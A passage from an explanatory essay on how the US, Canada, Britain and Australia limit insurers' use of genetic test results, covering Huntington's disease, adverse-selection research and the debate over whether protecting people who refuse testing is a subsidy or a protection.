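Genetic tests come closer than car monitors to showing what happens when people can refuse without penalty, because several governments have restricted what insurers may do with the results. The most contested are *predictive* tests, which estimate disease risk in people without symptoms.

The American ban on health insurers' use of genetic tests does not extend to life or long-term-care insurance, according to JD Supra's *How State and Federal Laws Are Addressing the Use of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*. Long-term-care insurance pays for nursing homes or help at home. States can go further, and Florida bars the use of genetic information in life, disability and long-term-care insurance (Society of Actuaries, 2021).

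Canada protects people who refuse to take a genetic test or disclose its result. The Parliament of Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2017) bars anyone from making either a condition of a contract or of particular terms in it. On a natural reading, that rules out discounts reserved for people who disclose a good result. The law firm Torys (2020) notes that a company may not turn people away for declining to disclose a result, and needs their written consent to use one. The Supreme Court upheld the law five to four.

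Britain relies on an agreement between the government and the insurers' trade association. Under the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), insurers may ask for only one predictive result, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life cover. The average life insurance payout in 2024 was £79,703, so the question rarely comes up.

Australia has the newest rules. Until this year, insurers followed a voluntary limit and could ask for genetic test results when someone wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover. Parliament passed a ban in April 2026 that applies to decisions made from October 8. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), an insurer may not use test results, or even the fact that someone has had or plans to have a test. It also may not request results, offer an incentive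 for them, or treat silence about them as a breach of the applicant's duty to disclose.

Under an exception to the ban, an insurer may use a result that the applicant volunteers with written consent, as long as the result does not make the decision worse for them. Insurers may still ask about family history and diagnosed disease. These two permissions leave room for a small version of the chain.

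Huntington's disease, for example, is an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, and a child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. Suppose 100 applicants each have an affected parent, and 50 of them carry the gene. If ten have been tested, about five will have learned that they don't carry it, and they can disclose the result to avoid the higher premium for family history. Of the 95 who remain, 53 percent are carriers. If all 100 had been tested and everyone without the gene had disclosed the result, the remaining 50 would all be carriers, and a family-history premium based on the cost of insuring them would in effect be a charge for having the gene.

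This matters little at present because many people at risk of Huntington's would rather not know, and only 5 to 10 percent take the test.

### What hidden results cost insurers

Insurers worry about *adverse selection*, in which costly customers are over-represented among buyers because they know more about themselves than the seller does. For example, someone who has secretly tested positive for Huntington's has a strong reason to buy long-term-care insurance at the ordinary price.

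Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Adverse Selection*, found that people who knew they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were more likely to hold long-term-care insurance, which insurers then sold without asking for genetic tests. They used a study that had followed about 1,000 people with an affected parent. About 10 percent of the general population held a policy, compared with 25 percent of untested people at risk and close to 50 percent of those who knew they carried the gene.

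Few people were tested, and the researchers had to infer most results from later symptoms or from what people said about their own risk. Among people who took the test, carriers were still about 30 percentage points more likely to be insured than non-carriers. This is the most convincing comparison, because chance alone decides who inherits the gene. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06).

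The result may not apply to life insurance. A carrier expects to die early, which makes a policy a good deal, but also expects to work fewer years and face high care costs, which leaves less money for premiums.

Oster and colleagues then modeled a single insurer selling one policy at one price. Some customers have an ordinary risk of needing care, and a few know they will need it. While the second group is small, ordinary customers cover its costs by paying slightly more. In the model, ordinary customers will pay at most $1,700 a year, while people who expect to need care will pay up to $6,500. Once the high-risk group reaches about 2.5 percent of the population, the insurer earns more by raising the price sharply and selling only to that group. Under a different assumption about demand, the switch comes at 5 percent.

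Seventeen years ago, they estimated that only about 0.1 percent of people could have known from a test that they would develop one of the diseases long-term-care insurers screened for. They warned that better tests for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease alone could bring the figure close to the threshold.

Official estimates for life insurance are also small. The Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024) put the cost of adverse selection under a total ban at about A$900,000 a year. It assumed 250,000 applications, 21 of them from people with Huntington's, 3 percent of whom would have no family history to report. That leaves 0.63 people a year, each buying twice the typical cover. The cost is about A$3.60 per application.

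This calculation is rough. It covers only Huntington's disease, and it starts from the number of people already diagnosed, although the people who could exploit the ban are undiagnosed carriers. It also counts the whole of each payout as a loss. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would add only A$36 to an application.

Figures from the insurers' trade body are consistent with this. Only 1,674 of more than 200,000 Australian insurance decisions in 2022 involved a genetic test. The test made no difference in 1,353 of them, helped the customer in 231 and hurt the customer in 90. The figures can't include people who avoided a test or never applied.

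In *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information*, a study for Canada's privacy commissioner, Hoy and Durnin (2012) expected no significant harm to insurers. The Australian Treasury quotes the study and found no evidence of such harm in countries with similar bans. It also found no evidence on whether those bans had led more people to take tests, which was the purpose of Australia's ban. British insurers have not asked to add a second disease to their list in over 20 years, and they presumably would have if hidden results had cost them much.

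Free refusal is affordable here because bad news is rare. Suppose one customer in 1,000 costs ten times as much as the others. The average cost is then 0.9 percent above the ordinary customer's, so an ordinary customer who could prove a clean result would save less than 1 percent. An insurer therefore loses little by ignoring clean results, and its rivals gain little by using them. By contrast, 40 of the 100 drivers have good news worth $200 or $400 a year.

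Genetic testing could become more like the drivers' case. Britain's health service plans to introduce risk scores that combine many genes with lifestyle, first in a study and later for the whole population. Everyone who is scored gets a result, and about half of the results are better than average. If the scores predicted disease well, Australia's exception for favourable results that applicants volunteer would begin to matter a great deal. The Actuaries Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance* (2026) says the size of the problem will depend on how many people take tests, how well the tests predict disease, and how much extra cover people buy after a bad result.

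### Subsidy or protection

Critics of free refusal say it subsidizes bad risks. When refusers pay $600, the safest drivers subsidize each $800 driver by $200 a year and each $1,000 driver by $400, even though those drivers could have braked more gently. Oster and colleagues similarly describe genetic privacy as a transfer from low-risk to high-risk people. Once the market they describe passes its threshold, even high-risk customers gain nothing from secrecy because they already pay full price, and everyone else goes without insurance.

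Supporters of the Australian ban argue that pricing by risk discourages genetic testing. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* welcomes the end of a penalty for taking a test that could protect someone's health. The Treasury's analysis cites a free DNA screening study in which 7,642 people registered interest and then did not take part. Of the 591 who explained why, 57 percent mentioned insurance. In other surveys, only 4 to 6 percent of people gave insurance as their main reason for avoiding a test. The Treasury assumed that between 1 and 10 percent of potential tests were being lost, and on that basis expected the ban to save the health system between A$1.3 million and A$13.8 million a year. At both ends of that range, the saving is more than its estimate of what adverse selection would cost.

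Car monitors produce savings when drivers share their data. The savings from genetic tests come from people who feel safe enough to get tested, so protecting those who refuse to share their results may produce the money that pays for the protection. Charging bad drivers more might prevent some accidents, but charging carriers more would not prevent any illness, because they can't change their genes. A subsidy to refusers is therefore easier to defend for genes than for driving. Withholding an insurance subsidy doesn't always save the money, because in the United States the government pays for most long-term care that private insurance doesn't cover.

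Much of the dispute also depends on who the refusers are. In the earlier case, half of each group never shares, for reasons unrelated to driving. Those 50 people cost $600 each on average, so charging them $600 each covers their total cost. The other refusers are the 20 drivers from the two highest-cost groups who could share but choose not to. They cost $18,000 and would pay $12,000, which accounts for the whole $6,000 shortfall.

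The insurer can't tell which of the 70 refusers are hiding a bad record. If it covers the shortfall by charging each of them $686, people who are hiding nothing pay about $4,300 of the extra $6,000. If it charges each of them $600, the 20 who are hiding a bad record receive an average of $300 a year each from other people. People who mainly want to prevent that transfer will call the $600 price a subsidy, while those who mainly want to avoid charging extra to people who are hiding nothing will call it protection.

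The cost of keeping refusers at $600 depends on how many people refuse for private reasons. If 90 percent of drivers never share, only four people are hiding a bad record, and the cost is $1,200, or $12 per driver. If 10 percent never share, 36 people are hiding a bad record, and the cost is $10,800. The promise therefore becomes more expensive for the insurer as more people agree to share.
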